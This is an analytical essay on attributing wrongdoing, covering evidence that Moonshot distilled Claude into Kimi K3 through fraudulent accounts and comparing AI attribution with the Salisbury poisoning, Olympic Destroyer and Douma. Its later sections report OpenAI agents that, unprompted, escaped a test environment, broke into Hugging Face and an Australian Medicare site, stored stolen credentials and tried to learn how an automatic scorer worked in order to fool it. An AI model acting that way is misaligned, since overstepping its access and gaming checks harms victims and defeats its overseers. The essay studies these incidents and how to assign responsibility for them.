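The most detailed evidence of what Moonshot did is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published five months before Kratsios's post. The report attributes over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts to the company by matching data attached to the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The requests focused on coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools. Anthropic said Moonshot later tried to reconstruct the reasoning Claude goes through before answering.

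Any one of these requests could have come from an ordinary customer. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and concedes that it may seem harmless by itself. It becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all target the same narrow skill. As with the rust, paint and brass at Kafr Zeita, the combination is harder to explain innocently than any one part. A company that tests AI models might also send many repetitive prompts, but it would have little reason to spread them over hundreds of accounts with false details.

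If Anthropic's description of its logs is accurate, they are strong evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's outputs in bulk. But outsiders have only a summary written by Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, and cannot check the matches themselves. The post also dates from 23 February, before Anthropic released Fable, the model Kratsios named, so the 3.4 million exchanges can't have been with Fable.

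On 21 July US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that US authorities were "finding watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones. This could have been the strongest evidence of all. A watermark, in the strict sense, is a hidden pattern that a developer deliberately puts into a model's text, for example by slightly favouring some words over others according to a secret key. A model trained on enough of that text may pick up the pattern. The developer can calculate how often the pattern would appear by chance. If the key amounted to 20 independent yes-or-no choices, an unrelated model would match all 20 about one time in a million.

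Bessent did not explain what he meant. He may have been referring to a real watermark, or loosely to any resemblance between the models, including a Chinese model that identifies itself by an American model's name. A watermark could have a likelihood ratio in the hundreds of thousands, while a looser resemblance might have a ratio of two or three. Without knowing which he meant, an observer can give the remark only as much weight as they give Bessent's word.

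K3 did sometimes give the wrong name. Soon after its release, users shared a screenshot in which it introduced itself as Claude, made by Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, then ran a statistical analysis of K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider. The LessWrong post *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* mentions that his method included supplying the opening of K3's reply and letting the model complete it. A count of many answers is better evidence than a screenshot, which is easy to fake and shows only that something happened once.

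How much the count proves depends on how often models call themselves Claude without having been distilled from it. Users have posted many conversations with Claude online, and a developer that collects web pages for training will collect some of them. The yellow rain accusation lacked a baseline of this kind, and establishing one for AI models would take a survey of how often they misname themselves. The LessWrong post *Some models don’t identify with their official name* describes one such survey. It reached the models through an intermediary that might have altered them or added hidden instructions, and it tested mostly single exchanges rather than long conversations. In the comments, one reader asked whether a wrong name always shows training on another model's output, in which case DeepSeek's outputs must have helped to train Claude in Chinese. The reply was that this was "extremely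 unlikely".

Suppose that 60 per cent of models trained heavily on Claude's outputs sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 10 per cent of other models do. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so seeing a model call itself Claude would raise an observer's probability that it was trained this way from 50 per cent to about 86 per cent. The same evidence gives almost no support to the claim that K3 learned from Fable in particular. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* notes that users had caught an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, calling itself Claude in January, months before Fable came out. K3 could have inherited the habit from the data that Moonshot used for K2.5.

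*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* also looked for a separate Claude personality inside Kimi that would appear when a user addressed the model as Claude. It found none, as Kimi's style and behaviour did not change. The post's explanation is that any Claude material had merged into Kimi's ordinary personality. That is possible, but a model with no Claude material would presumably have produced the same result.

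### The August study

The most careful public test appeared in August, when *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) compared K3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Models like these write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and American companies normally keep it hidden. The researchers used samples of this reasoning to test whether K3 responded to it as though it were familiar.

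In their main experiment, they gave K3 a problem, began its reasoning with the first 1 per cent of Opus's reasoning on the same problem, and let K3 write the rest. They measured how many short word sequences K3's answer shared with the beginning of Opus's answer, taking the best match from batches of up to 100 attempts. On one geometry problem, the borrowed opening was only "This is a known". K3's closest answer had an overlap of 0.80 with Opus's when its reasoning began with those four words, compared with 0.18 when it didn't.

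That example was striking but not typical. The researchers used 30 exam problems, half of them in science and mathematics, and ran the same test on Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. They also swapped openings between K3 and Inkling to see whether any model's opening words would have the same effect. Each row of the table shows the overlap with the answers of the model that supplied the opening.

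| Model tested | Opening taken from | Science and maths: without, then with the opening | Other subjects: without, then with the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160, 0.305 | 0.203, 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205, 0.217 | 0.239, 0.241 |
| K3 | Inkling | 0.337, 0.359 | 0.263, 0.272 |
| Inkling | K3 | 0.411, 0.414 | 0.306, 0.320 |

K3 moved towards Opus on 29 of the 30 problems. If the opening words made no difference, a result as strong as the one for science and mathematics would turn up by chance less than once in 50,000 experiments. None of the differences in the other three rows was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

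Two further tests supported the same conclusion. In the first, passages written by Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol were much more predictable to K3 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, than to Inkling and a DeepSeek model. In the second, an opening from Opus shifted the reasoning style of K3 and GLM-5.2 towards that of Opus, and one from GPT-5.6 Sol shifted K3's style towards Sol's. Inkling and another DeepSeek model showed no comparable change.

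Panfilov and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation" and called the results suggestive but inconclusive. They used few problems, mostly from standard tests, and their samples of hidden reasoning might not match the originals exactly. They also did not control the services that ran the models.

Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of Inkling's early training data, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). So the comparison model had learned from a Moonshot model, yet K3's opening words had no significant effect on it. Perhaps K2.5 differs too much from K3, or Thinking Machines used too little of its output. Either way, a model can learn from another company's models without showing this effect, so its absence in Inkling and DeepSeek's model does not clear them. Nobody can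 say how often the test would wrongly implicate a model that had never learned from Opus until somebody runs it on many models with known training histories.

The study's likelihood ratio for "K3's training included text from Claude models" is probably well above 1. The study is much weaker evidence of how Moonshot got the text, because researchers, customers and resellers all hold Claude outputs, and some publish them. The experiments used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could not show that K3 had learned from Fable.

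### Fifteen days, older models and common practice

Moonshot's defenders focused on the timing of the releases. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company had trained a new frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the post, along with AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". China's commerce ministry also cited the "extremely short interval" between the two countries' models.

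The joke is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, but Kratsios claimed only that Moonshot distilled Fable for K3's development, and the timing does not rule that out. Developers first give a model its general abilities in a long stage called pretraining, then refine particular skills in a shorter stage called post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that data from other models matters more immediately for post-training. A company could therefore train a nearly finished model on some of Fable's outputs.

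The fifteen-day figure may also be wrong. eWeek reports that Fable was restricted on 12 June, which implies that at least some people could use it before then. Anyone who saved its outputs then would have had nearly five weeks to train on them before K3 came out. The longer period makes the accusation more plausible, but it isn't evidence that Moonshot was an early user.

A second innocent explanation, at least for the Fable charge, is that K3 learned from older Claude models. This fits the public evidence better than the White House's version, because Anthropic's logs from February, K2.5's confusion about its name and the resemblance to Opus 4.8 all involve models other than Fable. If so, Anthropic might find Moonshot's conduct just as objectionable, but Kratsios's specific statement would be false, and Moonshot could truthfully deny it.

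The third explanation is that distillation is common practice. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended it in August as an important part of how open-source AI works. Experts quoted by Shen pointed out that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output. The commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and the Inkling case partly supports this. But Moonshot publishes its models for others to download and use, whereas Anthropic forbids access from China, so the two acts are less alike than the ministry suggested. Common practice is also an argument about whether distillation is wrong, and if anything it makes it more likely that Moonshot did it.

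The chip accusation had a different innocent explanation, since Moonshot could have rented time on servers in Thailand. Selling GB300 servers to a Chinese company without a licence would break US export rules, and a serial number on a machine in Moonshot's possession would be close to conclusive. But the American rule on large overseas rentals took effect only in November, and before then Chinese companies could rent advanced Nvidia chips abroad instead of importing them. Kratsios's statement about Thailand may therefore have been true without describing a violation. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the White House's account (Stan 2026, *White House*).

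### The answers and what came later

Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, and denied that they came from distillation, which means training on the outputs of another model. Both could have contributed, so proof that the architecture was new would not refute the accusation of distillation.

The Chinese government first replied directly on 27 July, when a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the charges lacked "any actual evidence", had no legal basis and applied a double standard. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington imposed sanctions. It did not offer to let anyone examine Moonshot's training data, but no agreement required it to, so an observer can infer very little from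 that.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.AI and other Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". In a joint advisory, the agencies said this broke the American companies' terms of use. The advisory contained more detail than earlier accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). CyberScoop quoted the agencies as describing distillation as "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded.

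Anthropic said the same month that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI reported disrupting an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI's report is short, but it matters because it comes from a second company with its own logs. The two companies compete with each other, but both also compete with Moonshot and would benefit from restrictions on it.

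In late November an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become harder to obtain. The person also said that the American companies' safeguards had slowed Moonshot down. If this is accurate, it comes close to confirming that Moonshot had been distilling Claude. But nobody outside Reuters can question the source, whereas British officials could question Vladimir Pasechnik about Biopreparat for as long as they liked. The account, as The Business Times carried it, does not mention Fable.

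Some observers have looked for confirmation in K3's weaknesses. The UK's AI Security Institute found that K3 did well on general tests but was far behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this gap is what one would expect if Moonshot had trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. Moonshot putting less effort into K3's cyberattack abilities could also explain the gap, so the finding is only weak evidence that K3 was trained on Claude's answers.

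### What K3's public weights could answer

When Kratsios made his accusation, Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights on 27 July, and The Insider thought this might clarify the model's origin. The open weights did help, because other companies could run K3 on their own machines. This let Panfilov and colleagues insert words into the model's reasoning and measure which text it predicted well. Moonshot also could not quietly change the model once the accusation was public, as it could have if K3 had been available only through its website. Downloaded copies of K3 can be tested again if researchers invent better methods, as can the cylinder that the OPCW kept in storage.

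The Treasury could settle the question of the watermarks by publishing the pattern and the method, because laboratories in several countries could then check K3's weights independently. The owner of the watermark might object, because publication would let Chinese developers strip it out of whatever they collected next. A neutral laboratory could run the check in secret, but everyone else would have to trust the laboratory.

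But a model's weights are a poor record of how it was trained. They contain no list of the documents Moonshot used, and a sentence from Claude affects them the same way whether it came from a fraudulent account or a public website. They also don't show which chips were used for training or who owned those chips.

| Question | Public evidence by December 2026 | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
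| Did K3 learn from Claude models? | Fairly strong | K3's training data, or a published watermark |
| Did Moonshot collect the outputs through fraudulent accounts? | Anthropic's account of its logs, partly supported by OpenAI | Independent access to the logs |
| Did it use Fable? | Kratsios's statement | Fable's logs compared with K3's training data |
| Did it acquire restricted chips? | Kratsios's statement | Serial numbers or sales records |
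| Was the distillation wrong? | No agreed standard | A rule that both countries accept |

A direct comparison of files could answer the first three questions within days, but neither Anthropic nor Moonshot has had to hand over anything. Anthropic could calculate hashes of Claude's answers to the suspect accounts, Moonshot could do the same for its training data, and a neutral examiner could look for matches. Moonshot might have reworded the answers, in which case the hashes wouldn't match, so the examiner would probably need to see some of the text itself.

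## Tying the act to a culprit

Proof that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers would identify a company, but it would not show whether the Chinese government had ordered the work or even known about it. Attribution needs separate evidence, as it did after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, when chemists identified the poison and other people used quite different evidence to work out who had brought it to the city.

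### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed in Salisbury with his daughter Yulia. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell ill. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret, and the British government asked the OPCW to check the finding.

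An OPCW team took blood from all three patients and checked their photo identification so that nobody could later claim the blood was someone else's. It also collected its own environmental samples and took portions of the British ones for comparison. The results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018). Four designated laboratories tested the team's samples, and the team stayed out of the British police investigation, as the OPCW explained separately.

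None of the summary's 12 short paragraphs names a suspect or a state. The only hint about the maker is a remark that the chemical was very pure. In a statement to the OPCW's executive council, published as *OPCW Executive Council meeting*, British officials said the purity pointed to a highly sophisticated laboratory. That rules out an amateur, but several governments have such laboratories. That May, the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, said his own country had made and destroyed a small amount of a Novichok. Because the chemical was so pure, the chemists also couldn't compare impurities, which had linked the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun to Syria's stock. Russia had declared no Novichok, so the OPCW had no official Russian sample to compare it with anyway.

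The police had better evidence about people. In September they announced that two men had flown from Moscow to London on 2 March under the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. Cameras had recorded the pair near Skripal's house on the day of the poisoning, and they flew back to Moscow that night. Tests found traces of Novichok in their London hotel room. This evidence connected the men to the poison and to Russia, but not yet to the Russian government.

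That last connection came from intelligence. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Prime Minister Theresa May told parliament that both men were officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and that the police assumed their names were aliases. By early October Bellingcat, an investigative network that uses public sources, had suggested that Boshirov was really a GRU officer called Anatoliy Chepiga.

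The OPCW confirmed the chemical in less than six weeks, but British police took six months to name two suspects. Neither man has stood trial, because Russia does not extradite its citizens. Most of the evidence against them came from British police and intelligence agencies, so a government that distrusted Britain could accept all of the OPCW's findings and still reject the charge against Russia.

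### Short lists and long ones

Chemical investigators usually start with a short list of suspects. A scarce agent such as sarin or Novichok limits the list to those who can make, buy or steal it. The use of aircraft can shorten it further. Syria's opposition groups had no air force, so evidence that a helicopter had dropped the cylinder at Kafr Zeita pointed to the government or an ally. Helicopters also need a base and artillery shells have a limited range, so an investigator with a map of the front line can exclude anyone who held no ground within range.

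Each of these clues can mislead. Somebody might steal a chemical agent, and Islamic State, which had no air force either, fired mustard gas in artillery shells. But even a mediocre clue is useful when there are few suspects. Suppose, for illustration, that a clue fits the culprit and, by coincidence, one in ten of the other suspects. If four armed forces could have carried out an attack, the clue will probably rule out all but the culprit, whereas if 200 hacking groups could have, about 20 innocent ones will remain.

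Cyberattacks are closer to the second case, because a hacker doesn't need rare materials or a nearby base. Past cyberattacks also provide the best available record of how governments and companies attribute digital acts.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malicious software disrupted computer systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, shortly before the opening ceremony. Security companies soon had copies of the software, which they named Olympic Destroyer. Nobody doubted that an attack had taken place, but the companies found clues pointing to three different countries. Intezer, which looks for reused code, found links to China. Kaspersky found an apparent link to Lazarus, a North Korean group, and other signs of a group widely believed to work for the Russian government, as SecurityWeek reported.

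The North Korean clue looked the strongest. Programs often contain a hidden record of the tools used to build them, and the record in part of Olympic Destroyer matched one from Lazarus software. But Kaspersky's researchers found that the record did not fit the program around it, and they concluded that somebody had deliberately copied it from Lazarus, according to Kaspersky's research site Securelist. Another copy of the software, which someone in France uploaded to a public scanning service on the day of the ceremony, supported their conclusion.

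Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) appeared on 9 March, four weeks after the attack. According to SBS, the sample came from a Kaspersky client, a ski resort in Pyeongchang. Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher, said he was certain the fingerprint was false but did not know who had planted it. Kaspersky is Russian, which if anything makes the finding more credible, because clearing North Korea drew more suspicion to Russia.

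Identifying the real culprit took much longer. US officials told The Washington Post in February 2018 that they blamed the GRU, but they published no evidence. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, US prosecutors charged six GRU officers with this and other operations, and the British government also blamed the GRU. Russia denied the accusations. None of the six has faced trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

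Analysts at Cisco Talos, a security research group, warned early on that investigators could not identify the attacker from the software without help from traditional intelligence. They added that a mistaken attribution could embolden a guilty state, which could then cite the mistake in its denial.

Software clues are weaker than chemical ones here mainly because they are easier to forge. The attackers framed North Korea by copying a short piece of data, whereas framing Russia with Novichok would have required a skilled laboratory and people willing to handle the nerve agent. As with a planted soil sample, the risk of forgery caps the likelihood ratio. If there is a one-in-five chance that another culprit would have planted the same clue, the ratio cannot exceed 5.

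### From a harmful action to a government

In a conventional cyber investigation, investigators connect software to a group and the group to a state. When an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) does the hacking, they also have to work out which model it was and who was running it.

| Link | Useful evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action to model | The victim's logs, the AI company's records | Different models may issue similar commands |
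| Model to operator | Accounts, payments, server addresses, stolen passwords | Anyone can run a published model, and accounts can be stolen |
| Operator to state | Orders, contracts, intercepted messages, testimony | The company, or the agent, may have acted alone |

Doubts add up along the chain. An investigator who is 80 per cent sure of each of three links, assuming the earlier ones hold, is only 51 per cent sure of the whole chain. Intelligence can sometimes make a link unnecessary. For example, an intercepted order to attack a particular company would implicate the state even if nobody identified the model.

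Identifying the model helps most when only its developer can run it. If the model's weights are public, as Kimi K3's are, anyone with suitable hardware could have run it.

### How OpenAI's agents were traced to Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent system had broken into its servers. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had reported the break-in to the police, but it had not publicly named a suspect. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know which model the agents ran on, or even whether that model was a commercial service with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody could download.

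OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, but nothing yet suggested a link to the attack. The next day OpenAI's staff found passwords and access keys for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company.

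OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. While investigating the attack, Hugging Face had also found the name of an internal OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI described this sequence in an August technical report. It had told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and it admitted this publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

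This is strong evidence because the two companies had collected it separately. A stranger could have planted the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's logs to frame OpenAI, but planting matching credentials inside OpenAI's systems as well would have been far harder. The companies found the match within a few days only because both wanted an answer and shared what they had. If the operator had been a military unit in a hostile country, Hugging Face would have had only a server name and some borrowed accounts to work from, and the foreign government would have had no reason to help.

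### The Medicare breach

OpenAI disclosed its own agent's attack on an Australian government website before the government knew about it. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It read public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's systems did not detect the intrusion.

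Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach in a review of its agents' past behaviour that it began after the Hugging Face affair. Without that affair, perhaps nobody would have found it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises emails and text messages, tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November, that show how slowly the news travelled.

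| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and close the website | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
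| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had made a public admission about a day after finding the evidence.

Australian officials knew that OpenAI's agent was responsible, but they still had to establish what it had done. They checked their logs to see whether it had gone further than OpenAI's email described. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that, according to Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher, officials were not confident they knew the answer until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. A confession firmly links a model to its operator, but the victim still relies on the operator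 for much of the other information about the incident.

Nobody accused the US government of ordering either break-in, so the two cases provide little evidence about how hard it would be to connect an operator to a state.

### The agent that acted without orders

OpenAI said in both cases that its models had done things nobody intended. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, accepted that explanation for the Medicare agent and told reporters, "It wasn't asked to." A state accused of an AI attack could give the same explanation, which would sometimes be true.

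The defence that an agent strayed is easier to believe because companies run agents so often. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If only one run in ten million led to an unauthorised break-in, a billion runs would produce about a hundred. Investigators would have to look at the pattern of targets. Stray agents should mostly break into sites that help with their assigned tasks, such as a health statistics website for a question about health spending. If a series of supposedly stray agents broke only into a rival's defence ministry, the defence would be less plausible.

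The best evidence would be the agent's instructions. OpenAI gave outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. The transcripts still allowed METR and Redwood to correct OpenAI's account of the motive. In July OpenAI had said that the agents broke in to steal test solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both accounts support the claim that nobody ordered the attack.

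Investigators could also give the same model the same instructions many times in a sealed environment and count how often it misbehaved, which no one can do with a soldier. But the rate depends heavily on the set-up. When OpenAI tested how often its models would compromise systems during the evaluation, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. An accused state that misdescribed its set-up could make an ordered attack look like an accident, or hide how predictable an accident had been.

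### What the law says about disobedience

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under these rules, a state is responsible for what its officials and armed forces do in their official role, even when they disobey orders. In one earlier case, Mexican officers killed a French citizen, Jean-Baptiste Caire, after he refused to give them money. In 1929, arbitrators held Mexico responsible because the men had used their position as officers.

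These rules concern people and institutions, and no international court is known to have applied them to an AI agent. Still, it would be odd if a state were less responsible for software its army launched than for a soldier with a will of his own. A lawyer could reach the same result by treating the agent as a weapon and the decision to launch it as the state's act. The rogue soldier is therefore a good comparison for an agent run by a government, and it would not excuse the accused state.

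A state answers for a private company's conduct if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986, when it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua but was not generally responsible for their abuses. American agencies claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. By the court's standard, even proof that it knew would not make the distillation China's act. If a company's AI agent does something an agreement forbids, the company's government can argue both that it did not direct the company and that the company did not direct the agent.

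A laboratory accident is a closer comparison for a company's agent. An important difference is that a state that blames an accident or rogue officers for the release of a chemical or biological weapon also admits having the weapon. Soviet officials could not blame the Sverdlovsk deaths on an accident at Compound 19 without admitting that the facility held deadly anthrax spores. A Syrian general who blamed rogue officers for a sarin attack would have admitted that Syria still had sarin. Eight days after the Salisbury poisoning, May said that either the Russian state had carried out the attack or it had lost control of its nerve agent, but Russia accepted neither explanation.

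Running a capable AI agent is legal almost everywhere, so a developer who claims that its agent escaped admits to nothing forbidden. The excuse is much less incriminating for an AI developer than for a government with a secret stock of nerve agent, and this will remain true unless an agreement makes losing control a violation in itself.

### A duty to control and report

Such an agreement could require each state to prevent AI agents on its territory from breaking into foreign systems, and to report within a fixed time any that did. An accuser would then have to show where the agent ran and whether the state reported it on time, but not what anyone had intended. The general law of state responsibility permits this because it requires proof of intent only when the rule allegedly broken requires it.

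There is a precedent from 1949, when the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mine explosions without ever establishing who had laid the mines. Two British warships had struck them in 1946 in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The court held Albania responsible because it watched the channel closely, must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The judges also allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the place where direct proof would have been.

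However, the court's ruling depended on what Albania knew. For a week after the Hugging Face attack, even OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible, so the US government could hardly have warned anybody. An AI agreement would also have to require monitoring, or governments could use ignorance as an excuse.

Australia has started to consider rules of this kind for companies. On 10 November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that no such duty exists yet. Officials will also study a new offence that could apply when a developer fails to take reasonable precautions and its model then causes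 harm (UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*). According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke compared AI to a gun and said nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was "loaded". The article adds that the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

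The two OpenAI cases show what adjudicating these duties would involve. The company reported promptly to Hugging Face but slowly to Australia. In September it announced a target of disclosing incidents within six business days, or twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, those periods would have ended on 20 and 28 August, well before the email of 10 September. OpenAI could reply that the period should start only once it had checked the facts. The parties would then argue about when the company knew enough, and the evidence for that is in its internal messages.

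On control, the Hugging Face case looks worse for OpenAI. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by agents in a test, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July OpenAI shut down an internal system after finding that someone had taken it over. It resumed the tests on 7 July after making repairs, and agents got out to the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. An adjudicator could assess those decisions without determining what any agent intended, although nearly all the dates come from OpenAI's own account.

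A strict duty might also discourage honesty. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. A company that expects a penalty for reporting may wait to see whether anyone notices. The Australian government is expected to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. States would need a similar bargain with each other. The channel the United States and China agreed to in September has no reporting threshold yet.

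Intent would still affect how a government responds. A government that could prove only poor control might demand compensation and better safeguards, while one that could prove that the attack was ordered might impose sanctions or retaliate. A state that had ordered an attack would therefore have good reason to claim it had only been careless.

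## Denial, fabricated charges and manufactured doubt

Bashar al-Assad's government never pleaded carelessness over chemical weapons, which would have meant admitting part of the accusation. It denied the attacks where investigators found sarin in survivors' blood as firmly as those where they found only traces of chlorine. Since strong evidence didn't stop the denials, the premise that denial works better against weak evidence has to be about the effect on the audience. It holds if weak evidence leaves more people and governments with no stake in the case unsure what happened.

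### Denial, doubt and dissent

A plausible denial is one that the available evidence does not exclude, whether or not it is true. The accused only has to make it. Manufactured doubt takes more work, because someone has to create uncertainty on purpose by attacking sound evidence or offering many rival explanations. Outsiders can seldom prove that purpose. The tobacco industry is the famous exception, because a Brown & Williamson executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product".

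Honest scientific dissent can look much like manufactured doubt from outside. But a specialist who has studied the evidence and thinks colleagues have misread it usually sticks to one explanation and can say what result would change their mind. Someone manufacturing doubt doesn't need to do either, because any explanation other than the accuser's will serve their purpose.

Even a plainly wrong objection doesn't prove bad faith. In April 2018 Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, read from a confidential laboratory report on the Salisbury poisoning that mentioned traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people but rarely kills. He suggested that BZ had poisoned the Skripals. According to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026), the laboratory had detected BZ in a control sample that the OPCW used to check the laboratories' work. Lavrov may have misunderstood, but he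 could have asked the OPCW before he spoke. He didn't, and his claim made a safeguard against laboratory error look like a reason to distrust the laboratory.

### The attack on Douma

On 7 April 2018, as Syrian forces fought to retake Douma, an opposition-held city on the edge of Damascus, dozens of people died in an apartment building there. A yellow gas cylinder lay over a hole in the building's roof terrace, and a second lay on a bed in another building nearby. The opposition agreed to surrender the city the next day. On 14 April, before any inspector had reached the buildings, the United States, Britain and France responded by firing missiles at Syrian government sites. If the chemical attack was a hoax, three governments had attacked Syria over it, so both sides had a strong interest in what the inspectors concluded.

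The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission entered the first of the two buildings 14 days after the attack and the second 18 days after, with Russian military police guarding the area. In its final report, published in March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon, but it did not name a culprit. The National noted that the mission found no evidence of a nerve agent, which some parties to the war had alleged.

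Syria asked the OPCW how a cylinder could break through a ceiling and come to rest on a bed without wrecking the bed, and why the wood under it was full of chlorinated compounds if inspectors had found no leak. Syria concluded that someone had carried the cylinder in and opened the valve. The OPCW (2019) replied that experts from three countries had separately analysed the cylinders' impact, and that the one in the bedroom could have hit the floor and bounced. It said the chemicals in the wood came from a leak before the inspectors arrived. The OPCW also disclosed that the mission had collected only four of the 11 blood plasma samples itself and that witnesses had supplied the other seven.

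Russia also sent a critique. According to EA WorldView, it mostly denied that a helicopter had dropped the cylinders and did not contest the finding of chlorine. By then the chemical evidence was hard to dispute, but nobody had filmed the cylinders falling through the roofs.

The OPCW's attribution team then investigated the case and found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that the one on the roof had killed 43 people whom the team could name (OPCW, 2023). The team had 66 witness statements, data on 70 samples and almost 80,000 simulated trajectories. But Syria would not let it visit the buildings. The team also could not examine the cylinders, whereas its colleagues were later able to do so at Kafr Zeita. Syria had told the OPCW in 2018 that it was keeping the Douma cylinders in a secure place, but in July 2021 it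 announced that they had been destroyed.

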